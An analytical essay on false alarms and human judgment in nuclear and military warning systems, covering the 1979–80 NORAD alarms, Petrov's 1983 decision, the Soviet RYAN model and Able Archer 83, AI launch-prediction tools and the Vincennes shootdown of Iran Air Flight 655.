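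Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He had no radar data to confirm or refute this, because ground radars cannot detect a missile fired from the American interior until it climbs above their horizon. He told the BBC in 2013 that he knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. The familiar accounts mention no movement of Soviet forces, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the archives are mostly closed. The usual explanation of the fault is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like missile exhaust to the satellite.

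Petrov gave different reasons for his decision at different times. In the best-known version, which he gave the *Washington Post* in 1999, he had a gut feeling and reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He often added that engineers had rushed the satellites into service and that he knew their flaws. In the BBC interview he said the alert had passed some thirty automatic checks so cleanly that he became suspicious. He also said that the operators watching the satellite's optical picture had seen no missiles, although his instructions were to go by the computer. He put the odds that the alert was real at about even, and thought that his colleagues, all career soldiers, would have reported an attack.

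These reasons are compatible, but they have different implications. If Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because it showed so few missiles, a fault that displayed five hundred might have convinced him. If he relied mainly on his knowledge of the system's flaws, he would have trusted a more reliable system more and been less likely to question its false alarms. If he relied mainly on the optical operators, he had a second human reading of the same satellite, and his achievement was to believe it against instructions.

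It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither Russia nor the United States would decide on nuclear use from a single source of data, and that radar and other systems would have to confirm an attack. That may be true, but a government would have reason to say so even if it weren't. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would have had the same few minutes to decide whether to wait for the radars.

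### Why the crews could refuse

In the American false alarms, officers could tell that the warning was wrong because they had a second machine to compare it with. When SAC's screen showed hundreds of submarine missiles, the satellites and radars showed none, which made the judgment easy. Neither error began in a sensor, but dual phenomenology still helped because the sensor data also reached the officers by a path that bypassed NORAD's computers. Accounts of these incidents usually credit human judgment without mentioning this second source. Brown did so in 1979, as did Hart and Goldwater in 1980, when they wrote that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part.

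Implausible attack patterns helped officers recognize only some of the false alarms. Officers told the senators that in June 1980 the reported missile numbers changed illogically and differed between command posts. In November 1979 the pattern was convincing, and the only sign of a false alarm was that the sensors had detected no missiles. The five missiles reported to Petrov in 1983 were an odd pattern for an attack, but a limited strike on command posts would look odd too.

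Familiarity with the system's faults helped Petrov and the test teams of March 1980, but SAC still started its bombers' engines on 6 June because policy required it. According to an excerpt from the recommendations to Carter that June, held by the National Security Archive, the bombers' alert must rise on any missile warning, "however unlikely" it may later seem. After the June alarms, the Air Force told SAC's duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first, under most conditions.

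Having time to wait for confirmation also mattered. Robert Gates, later CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of some 250 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. Brzezinski held off calling the president until he had confirmation, and Odom rang with the all-clear a minute before Brzezinski meant to make the call. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. Gates's mention of an exercise tape fits 1979, while the figure of 2,200, made of twos and zeros, looks more like the 1980 chip failure.

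On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". After the June 1980 alarms, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to make the forces and their command posts able to survive an attack, so that a president could choose when to respond.

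### If one score had replaced the separate screens

Suppose that in each case the officers had seen a single fused alert with a confidence score instead of several displays.

The 1979 alarm would have been much harder for software to catch. The false data appeared in the computer that combined the sensor reports, and officers caught the error using reports that had not passed through that computer. Software scoring the test scenario would probably have rated it a likely attack, because no all-out attack has ever happened and developers would have to train the software on simulations much like this one. But the outcome depends on where the error enters. If the software had received the live sensor feeds and compared them with the scenario, it could have flagged the mismatch faster than any officer.

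In June 1980 a faulty chip introduced the error after the analysis, while NORAD's computer was preparing the message. A fusion program at NORAD would have correctly reported no threat, but the chip could then have corrupted its score on the way to SAC. In that case, officers at SAC would have seen a single wrong score, without the jumping totals and already-landed missiles that made the actual warning suspect. They could still have caught the error by telephoning NORAD, whose own screen was clean, provided they had time for the call and believed the person who answered over the score.

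The Soviet system in 1983 was already close to producing a single machine-scored alert, and it gave a false alarm its highest confidence score. Better data fusion might have lowered that score, for example by including the optical picture or accounting for how sunlight behaves at that time of year. Radar data would not have helped in the first minutes, because the radars would have detected nothing that early even in a real attack. A program that treated the lack of radar detections as evidence against an attack would have been right that night, but it would also have underrated the threat in the first minutes of a real one.

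So a fused alert is mainly a problem if it replaces the separate channels. Keeping the raw feeds on a neighbouring screen would preserve the check that worked in 1979 and 1980, as long as officers had time to look at them.

### What the caught alarms cannot prove

These cases cannot show how often people accept a false alarm as real, because they are famous for having been caught. A false alarm that led to a launch would have ended the series. The record of caught alarms is also incomplete because of secrecy and poor record-keeping. The public learned of the May 1980 alarm only in 2012, and NORAD kept no records of computers sending false data before June 1980, although its staff guessed that it happened two or three times a year.

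The result also depends heavily on which events count as alarms. If officers caught three false alarms out of three, the true rate at which they accept false alarms as real could still plausibly be as high as 63 per cent (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). But Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, held on detections that might have threatened North America. If all 147 had been false alarms that the officers rejected, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 2 per cent (0.98¹⁴⁷ ≈ 0.05). Neither figure is very informative. Some of the detections may have been real launches, and most were probably routine, so they are weak evidence of how officers would treat a convincing picture of an all-out attack.

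The circumstances of the American alarms were also favourable. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that defence officials might have launched bombers, or worse, if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, between the two American alarms, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one of them at first seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown a real launch at the same time as the false warning. The 1983 alarm is better evidence of how people respond to a false alarm under tension, since Petrov dismissed it in a tense year, but he was only one man, and he thought his colleagues would have acted differently.

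People did not catch every error before acting on it. None of the false warnings led to a missile launch, but SAC started its bombers' engines in response to two of the three in May and June 1980. Hart and Goldwater considered that a prudent, reversible step, and it was far from an attack. Seven months later, GAO wrote that the same false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond with an alert of their own. An unnamed official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

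## RYAN: the Soviet computer model of an enemy's intentions

RYAN, short for the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet attempt at strategic warning, before any launch, whereas the crews in 1979, 1980 and 1983 were judging missiles supposedly already in flight. From 1981, two Soviet intelligence services, the KGB and the military's GRU, told officers around the world to look for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. The KGB had already built a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength, and its results added to the fear of such a strike.

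The United States was not preparing a first strike, so RYAN's officers were looking for preparations that did not exist. Most public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but it never saw the model's data, so its figures about the model are second-hand. The National Security Archive (2015) published the report after a 12-year fight to declassify it, with many passages still redacted.

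### A score for national strength

The KGB put the model into service in 1979. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without a computer model. The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements. Specialists reportedly drew these elements from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

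The model fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and measured Soviet power on the same scale. The experts behind it thought the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior at 40, safe from a first strike at 60 and comfortably so at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

The Board does not give the formula. The simplest one that fits its description is a weighted average:

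score = 100 × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ)

Here each *r* is the Soviet level of one element as a fraction of the American level, and the weights *w* add up to one. In an invented example, the Soviet Union has 90 per cent of American military strength and 35 per cent of American economic strength. If the two count equally, the score is 62.5, which is safe. If military strength counts for only a fifth, the score is 46, close to the danger line. Whoever set the weights could therefore decide how frightening the result was, and readers of the monthly figure would not have seen the weights.

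KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger, and nothing in this calculation measured American intentions. Weights based on the Second World War made the assumption look more reasonable than it was, because a much weaker country with nuclear weapons can still destroy a stronger one. American simulations that the Board used to approximate the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans needed. Any American president would still have had to expect about 1,500 warheads in return.

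The 1990s were a rough test of the assumption. Russian power must have fallen below 40 on any plausible version of the scale, and the United States did not attack. The test isn't clean, since Russia kept its nuclear weapons and was no longer the same kind of rival. The model may well have been correct that the Soviet Union was falling behind, but it was a mistake to treat that decline as a sign of American aggression.

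It is unclear how much Soviet leaders relied on the score. The Board reports that if it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would have warned them that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words that introduce the claim, so outside readers cannot tell who made it or how firmly. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had linked the model to any war plan. It suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to the leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

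*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study published by the CIA, describes an early 1981 estimate in which the KGB used a computer program to conclude that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Fischer writes that the estimate was "more of a long-range forecast than a storm warning", but that the Politburo treated it as an urgent warning.

### What the officers had to look for

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the collection effort to KGB officers in 1981. The National Security Archive (2018) dates his speech to 25 March, while the Board and Fischer put it in May. A new KGB institute asked for more time to work out what signs to look for, but had to finish the first instructions by November. Some officers abroad thought the rush had produced poor instructions.

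The best-known version of the RYAN instructions is a telegram the KGB sent to its London station in February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for the British, smuggled it out of the embassy in his pocket, according to CrimeReads. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe its 20 tasks in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German and Soviet files with commentary. Officers were to find out how much blood the blood banks held, watch the people who would make a nuclear decision, and keep an eye on the heads of churches and banks. The Board lists other instructions to track the movement of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings.

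By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators. Many appear in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue that it shared with the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. Signs of an imminent attack included:

- an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House
- former presidents arriving in Washington
- several officials leaving the same dinner early
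- leave bans for troops
- missile submarines hurrying out of port

Nate Jones, a commentator in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, thinks the full list of warning signs makes RYAN look more rational than its reputation suggests. Officers had, for example, found out about the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Benjamin Fischer replies in the same collection that the method suited an age when armies needed weeks to mobilize. He suspects that the KGB's researchers reused lessons from Hitler's surprise invasion of 1941. Some items, such as mass slaughter of cattle, copied what the Warsaw Pact itself would have done before a war.

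A surprise attack might also have produced few of these signs, so their absence would not have shown that the Soviet Union was safe. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984), the East German spy chief Markus Wolf recorded the views of Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence. Shapkin pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always ready to fire, so a decision to attack need not set off every indicator. He wanted to keep only the signs that an attacker could not avoid.

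Signs of war on some of RYAN's indicators would not have shown that the Soviet Union was in danger. Stasi officers reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, at least to some degree. Suppose each of those independently had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any month for innocent reasons. Officers would see about eleven signs of war in an average peaceful month, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 100,000 (0.95²²⁶). In practice, the indicators were not independent. When the United States invaded Grenada in October 1983, officials in Washington presumably worked late, cancelled trips and filled car parks all at once. Any crisis would set off several indicators together, whether or not it had anything to do with the Soviet Union.

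Fischer found that the indicator lists, unlike the elements in the computer model, had no weights or ranking, and found no sign of how many indicators would add up to a warning. The lists also lacked a comparison with an ordinary month. Stasi officers came to see the need for one, and in a 1986 report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive they call it a "proven axiom" that one can judge unusual signs only against a continuously monitored normal situation.

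### How the reports fed the fear

Gordievsky described RYAN as a vicious circle. The Board gives enough detail, mostly about the London station, to follow it round.

Moscow's February 1983 instructions required a report on signs of war every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. None of the London officers who handled political reporting for RYAN believed that an attack was near, and two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still reported what they could find. In March 1984 the station took an account of a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That month a junior officer sent a second urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles.

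The reports reached Moscow without context and, as was usual in the KGB, without specific sources. Moscow could hardly have known that one had started as a newspaper story, or whether the two described the same event. It then praised the London station, calling a report on a local campaign for blood donors especially interesting, and asked for more, including surveillance of banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

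A simple equation shows why this could go on without any change in American behaviour:

expected number of alarming reports = number of checks × chance that an innocent check turns up something alarming

If Moscow orders twice as many checks, it should expect twice as many alarming reports in peacetime. If it takes the increase as evidence of danger and orders more checks, the count rises again. Moscow could correct for this by dividing the number of alarming reports by the number of checks, but officers would have to report when they looked and found nothing. The fortnightly reports could have supplied some of that information, but officers in London often failed to send them, and Moscow praised officers who had found something.

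The human check worked at the first step but made no difference. The officers disbelieved the evidence they sent, but the format of their reports gave them no way to record that. A blood drive counted as a sign of war whether or not the officer reporting it thought it was one. This failure differs from accepting a machine's wrong advice, because hardly anyone in London was misled.

The KGB tried to improve the system. In his 1984 talks with the Stasi, Shapkin warned against being deceived by the sheer number of indicators. Officers abroad were to receive tasks based on the list of indicators rather than the list itself, partly to stop them from writing boilerplate. He also warned that, in Soviet experience, ambitious computer projects were prone to fail. By then the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN, including 50 for a new division in Moscow.

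Much of this account depends on Gordievsky, who saw RYAN from one station and left London in the mid-1980s. The East German files confirm that the indicators existed and that officials worried about false signs. They contain less about how reports from other stations affected anyone in Moscow.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It closely followed other manoeuvres in a series that, according to the Nuclear Museum, involved about 100,000 troops that autumn. Soviet intelligence watched such exercises every year. In 1983 NATO tried a new procedure for nuclear orders and simulated a step-by-step move from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier scenarios had started at general alert. Some American aircrews taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

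The 1984 catalogue of RYAN indicators was inconsistent about military exercises. In one entry, unusual activity at NATO headquarters is suspicious only if it isn't part of a large staff exercise. Other entries treat a large exercise as a warning sign, or as a possible pretext for keeping troops ready. An officer could therefore read the same exercise as an innocent explanation for the activity or as cover for an attack. According to the February 1983 telegram, NATO's nuclear consultations were probably a stage of immediate preparation for a strike, which should be expected seven to ten days after a preliminary decision.

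On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told its stations in Western Europe to report on an alert at American bases. Gordievsky said that there was no such alert and that the message implied the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The Board also found unusual Soviet military activity. Some units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the forces that would use them. Commanders stopped nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November, apparently to have as many aircraft as possible ready. They also had some forces ready around the clock to act within thirty minutes. The Soviet alert seems to have ended with the exercise on 11 November.

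Historians disagree about what this means. The Board concluded that Soviet leaders were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", though it found it hard to gauge how worried they were. Fischer agreed in 1997 that the wider war scare had been real, and the National Security Archive reads the Board's report the same way. On this view, some Soviet forces were preparing to strike first or retaliate, and a badly timed coincidence could have been extremely dangerous.

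The CIA was among the sceptics at the time. In December 1983 its analysts wrote that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon, according to the National Security Archive. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 likewise treated Soviet statements as propaganda. Fischer had moved towards the sceptics by the time of *Forecasting Nuclear War* (2014). He called himself the "most culpable" of the commentators mesmerized by the tone of Gordievsky's documents, and judged that the Soviets were nervous but not "shaking in their boots". Andropov privately told the head of the Stasi in May 1981, the month in which he may have launched RYAN, that the Americans wanted superiority but were "not willing to start a war". Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Politburo in 1983 that the United States would not dare to use nuclear missiles without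 enough reason.

Bureaucratic records are also consistent with the sceptics' view. In a Stasi summary dated 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began, a KGB deputy chairman is reported as saying that work on preventing a surprise attack was continuing but that Moscow had not yet taken central decisions. The Stasi did not begin systematic collection until 1985.

It seems well established that Soviet leaders feared an American drive for superiority, and even Fischer, in his later work, accepts that their fear was genuine. It is much less certain that they thought an attack might come that particular week. Moving nuclear weapons and shortening readiness times could be a response to real alarm or a precaution by commanders who thought an attack unlikely. American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilization. Jones notes that the KGB's monthly RYAN report for November 1983 is not available, and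 censors removed much of the Board's military evidence. No published document shows that the model's score or a count of indicators set off the alert.

The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing in response. The Board thought they were right, but that they acted on "instinct, not informed guidance". It criticized the analysts more strongly for explaining away facts that didn't fit a single confident conclusion. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, with its probability and the consequences of wrongly dismissing it. The analysts had made this mistake without any computer model, so removing the Soviet model would not by itself have produced good judgment in Moscow.

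The RYAN routine continued after the scare. The KGB's *About detection of indicators for a sudden nuclear missile attack* (April 1989) still listed signs of a possible attack, including a meeting of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, later dismissed RYAN as "window dressing".

### Predicting launches now

American planners use "left of launch" for action against a missile before it takes off, because the period before launch lies to the left on a timeline. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article in The New Republic, traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and the Navy. The methods include cyberattack, sabotage and air strikes on launchers. The article reports that cyberattack and sabotage hampered North Korean missile tests during the Obama administration, and that the military is increasingly using AI to predict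 launches and locate the equipment a strike would have to destroy.

Rhombus, one of the companies selling such predictions, has won a $200 million contract from the U.S. Air Force, according to the magazine. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, claims that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American national security apparatus did. Rhombus officials also say they helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though it could have been mistaken for it. Both claims come from people with a stake in the company, but if the second is true, it is a good argument for the technology, since better information about intentions can also show that an alarm is false.

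The New Republic reports that a Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent accuracy rate is impossible to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about. A program that predicts each day that a quiet missile base will stay quiet will almost always be right, but its record would tell us little about whether it could predict when the base would become active.

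Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack. She notes that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would combine intelligence from many sources and find connections that analysts miss. The Soviets built RYAN for a similar purpose, with far less capable sensors and software.

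### What machine learning would inherit

Machine learning systems find patterns in examples. Engineers have examples of thousands of missile launches, but none of the preparations for a nuclear first strike against a nuclear-armed country, because no one has ever launched one. The 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power are also too short a record to show how likely such an attack is. Like the short run of caught false alarms, they cannot rule out a chance of nearly 4 per cent a year, or one a thousand times smaller.

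Developers can use substitutes, but each depends on an assumption. Before a conventional invasion, such as Russia's of Ukraine, an army has to move into place, while a country with missiles on constant alert may have little to move. Exercises show how NATO rehearses a nuclear release, and that rehearsal made Able Archer look suspicious. Simulated attacks reflect what their designers think an attacker would do, so a system trained on them will look for those signs, just as KGB officers looked for the slaughter of cattle.

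Even a good detector is hard to use when the event it looks for is rare. How much an alarm should count depends on the base rate, meaning how likely the event is before anyone considers an alert. Suppose real attack preparations take place in one week out of 10,000, or about once in 190 years, and a system detects them 99 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm in only 1 per cent of peaceful weeks. Over those 190 years it would produce about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. These error rates are invented and probably too low. Developers could measure the rate of false alarms in peacetime, but not the rate at which the system would miss real preparations, because they have no examples to test it on.

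The forecasts are even harder to score if governments act on them. When a military destroys a launcher because software predicted an attack, nobody will learn whether the missile would have been launched. The officials who ordered the strike will probably count it as a success. If engineers then add the case to the training data as a correct prediction, the system's forecasts will become more confident because of a strike that its own prediction prompted.

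Collection could go wrong as it did in London. If software points satellites at the bases it has already flagged as suspicious, analysts will see more suspicious activity there. Modern systems could handle this better than the KGB did, because a computer can log every search, including those that find nothing, and compare the results with years of ordinary activity. It could also keep each report attached to its source, to avoid counting a newspaper story and a broadcast about the same exercise as separate evidence. Where developers have real outcomes to learn from, as they do for missile tests, they need not guess 40,000 weights by hand. Where they have none, someone still has to decide how much each indicator matters, and that decision will be harder to find inside a trained network than in a list of weights.

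Trying to predict an enemy's behaviour can also change it. The New Republic quotes John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as calling the widespread use of AI to track other countries' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". A government that thinks its missiles are easy to find may disperse them or keep them readier to fire, and a system monitoring for attack preparations would then report more of them.

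## The Aegis cruiser Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The ship's computers had largely correct information, but the officers acted on a wrong description from their own colleagues. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the wrong information was on the screens, and officers rejected it.

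The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis also recorded what the radar detected and what many of the operators did at their consoles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony almost second by second. The military was investigating itself, and censors removed many passages, but the technical findings look solid because sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same climb and the same kind of identification signal from the airliner. The tapes did not capture what the captain and his main air-defence adviser did at their consoles, so the only evidence for that is testimony.

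### Seven minutes

American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit one of the warships, USS Stark, by mistake. Commanders then stressed to captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both its air force and airliners, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

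At 10:13 local time that Sunday, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, on a course towards the two ships. The table shows the flight's recorded altitude alongside what people on the Vincennes did. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | On the Vincennes |
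|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after take-off | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 28 | About 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
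| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, the crew begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the launcher |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The airliner climbed steadily the whole way. It stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor but flew more than three miles from the centre line. Rogers considered that suspicious, because airliners in the Gulf usually kept to the middle.

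The officers on the Vincennes also counted the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings as evidence of an attack. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one, and thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic control to be listening. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports a harsher finding from the inquiry by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization, that the ship used the wrong frequency and addressed an Iranian aircraft that did not exist. The claim about the frequency fits only some of the warnings in Fogarty's log, but the claim about the address fits better. The log includes a warning to an "Iranian F-14", and Fogarty agreed that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. An airline pilot who heard the warning to an F-14 would have had no reason to reply.

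### Where the F-14 came from

Aircraft carry equipment that answers radio queries with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Civil and military aircraft both send Mode III replies, while only military aircraft send Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit, and Aegis recorded no other reply for it.

The identification supervisor was also using a separate console, which briefly showed a Mode II reply with code 1100, a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The console picked up replies from one chosen distance, which did not update as an aircraft moved. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the runway and left the console set to that distance for about 90 seconds after the plane had flown on. Fogarty thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, because the weather that day let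 radio signals travel unusually far.

A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again and got only Mode III, but this made no difference. Another operator had labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the ship's large screens, and nobody removed the label.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and denied that this mistake was critical. He argued that without it the aircraft would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the more important decision came in the first minute, when an operator followed procedure and labelled an unknown aircraft an enemy. From then on, the crew needed evidence that the aircraft was harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe said the captain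 "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed".

Recent experience also encouraged the crew to expect a fighter. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet in a single week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area that controllers in Oman covered. Most aircraft in the sky were probably civilian, but a sailor who had just challenged one would naturally have thought of the others the Navy had challenged, which were mostly military.

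### A descent that never happened

Crowe called the altitude reports "by far the most puzzling mistake". Until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the crew gave Rogers correct altitudes. Then the tactical information coordinator, whose own console showed the aircraft climbing, began to announce that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a man who is certain that he is watching an attack unconsciously alters new information until it fits. Their explanation is plausible, but they reached Bahrain after the hearings had ended, and no one can test a diagnosis of what someone misperceived for thirty seconds in battle.

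Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator called out distances and his listeners took them for altitudes, or that he swapped the two numbers on his screen. This is easy to imagine because the aircraft was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away, so calling out "eleven, ten, nine" as it came closer would have sounded like a dive. Even if so, expectation probably played a part, because people who thought they were watching a scheduled airliner climb would have been more likely to question the numbers.

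Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but perhaps only because they had heard it from him. Several later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The air control supervisor recalled the aircraft being at that altitude when it was six miles away, but Fogarty found that it was there 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, while it was falling into the sea. The ship's report that day described the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet at the time of the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. By then the error had passed through every level of command above the ship.

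The ship's displays made the mistaken label harder to notice. The four large screens in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the fighting, showed a flat map with symbols and labels, including the one the crew had typed in for the aircraft. They could not show altitude as it changed. To find the altitude, which contradicted the label, an officer had to look away at a small readout on a separate console. One screen also showed the air corridor as a single line, slightly out of place, with no sign of its width.

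### How the captain gave approval

Two people above the coordinator had to approve the shot. The first was Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander, aboard another ship in Bahrain. The crew of the Vincennes told him that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and asked whether he agreed that they should fire. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no live data link to check the identification, so he could judge only whether firing on an F-14 was justified.

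Rogers learned of the threat about four minutes before he fired. For most of that time he was fighting the gunboats, which he thought more dangerous. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship had turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. His screen was set to show the boats. He left the air picture to his adviser, an experienced officer beside him, and usually did not read the console figures himself because he thought the operators were better at it.

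Captain Rogers's adviser asked to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he expected from a fighter. When an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The aircraft kept coming, and by about ten miles he thought he could wait no longer. General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide.

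The adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that he relied on the operators "because I reacted to people", whom he knew to be reliable. The ship had put an inexperienced officer in the post that would normally have provided a second check on those reports. Crist sent the adviser a private letter of censure. Crowe thought it impossible to double-check every report in battle and recommended withdrawing the letter, which the defence secretary did. Yet Crowe wrote that someone in the adviser's position should confirm any report that changes the situation just before firing.

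The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, could have provided another check. Two men aboard judged the aircraft to be a pilgrim flight to Mecca, and one remembered growing excitement and shouting about an airliner. The captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because he saw an altitude of about 11,000 feet and it would not pass close to his ship. The published timeline shows no message to the Vincennes about these judgments, although Rogers had command of both ships by then.

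Whether a correct altitude would have saved the airliner is in dispute. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked and so many other signs looked hostile. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had taken his information only from the Aegis computers, he "might not have engaged". Crowe's argument is reasonable about altitude alone, but it is weaker if the other signs were also partly the crew's mistakes, as the F-14 signal was.

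### Deference, aversion or expectation

Aegis measured Flight 655 climbing, but crew members on the Vincennes announced that it was descending. This makes it hard to sustain the common view that the case proves crews defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treat it as a case of bias against automation. They write that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and the crew did not seem to recognize this. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite that earlier paper and go further, saying that the crew "rejected" the system's output, which would make it a case of algorithm aversion.

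Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing but did not identify it as an airliner, so accounts in which the crew rejected correct information from the system are right only about the climb. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". A Mode III reply did not prove that an aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along civilian routes.

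"Rejected" also implies that the two men considered the output and disbelieved it. The coordinator seems to have misread his console or garbled what he read, and the adviser did not look. As far as anyone can tell, neither man distrusted the system. They had already decided what the aircraft was, and that shaped what they noticed. The crew even deferred to a machine to some extent at the start, when the supervisor took one reading from a badly designed console as proof of an F-14 and his colleagues kept the label after a second query failed to confirm it.

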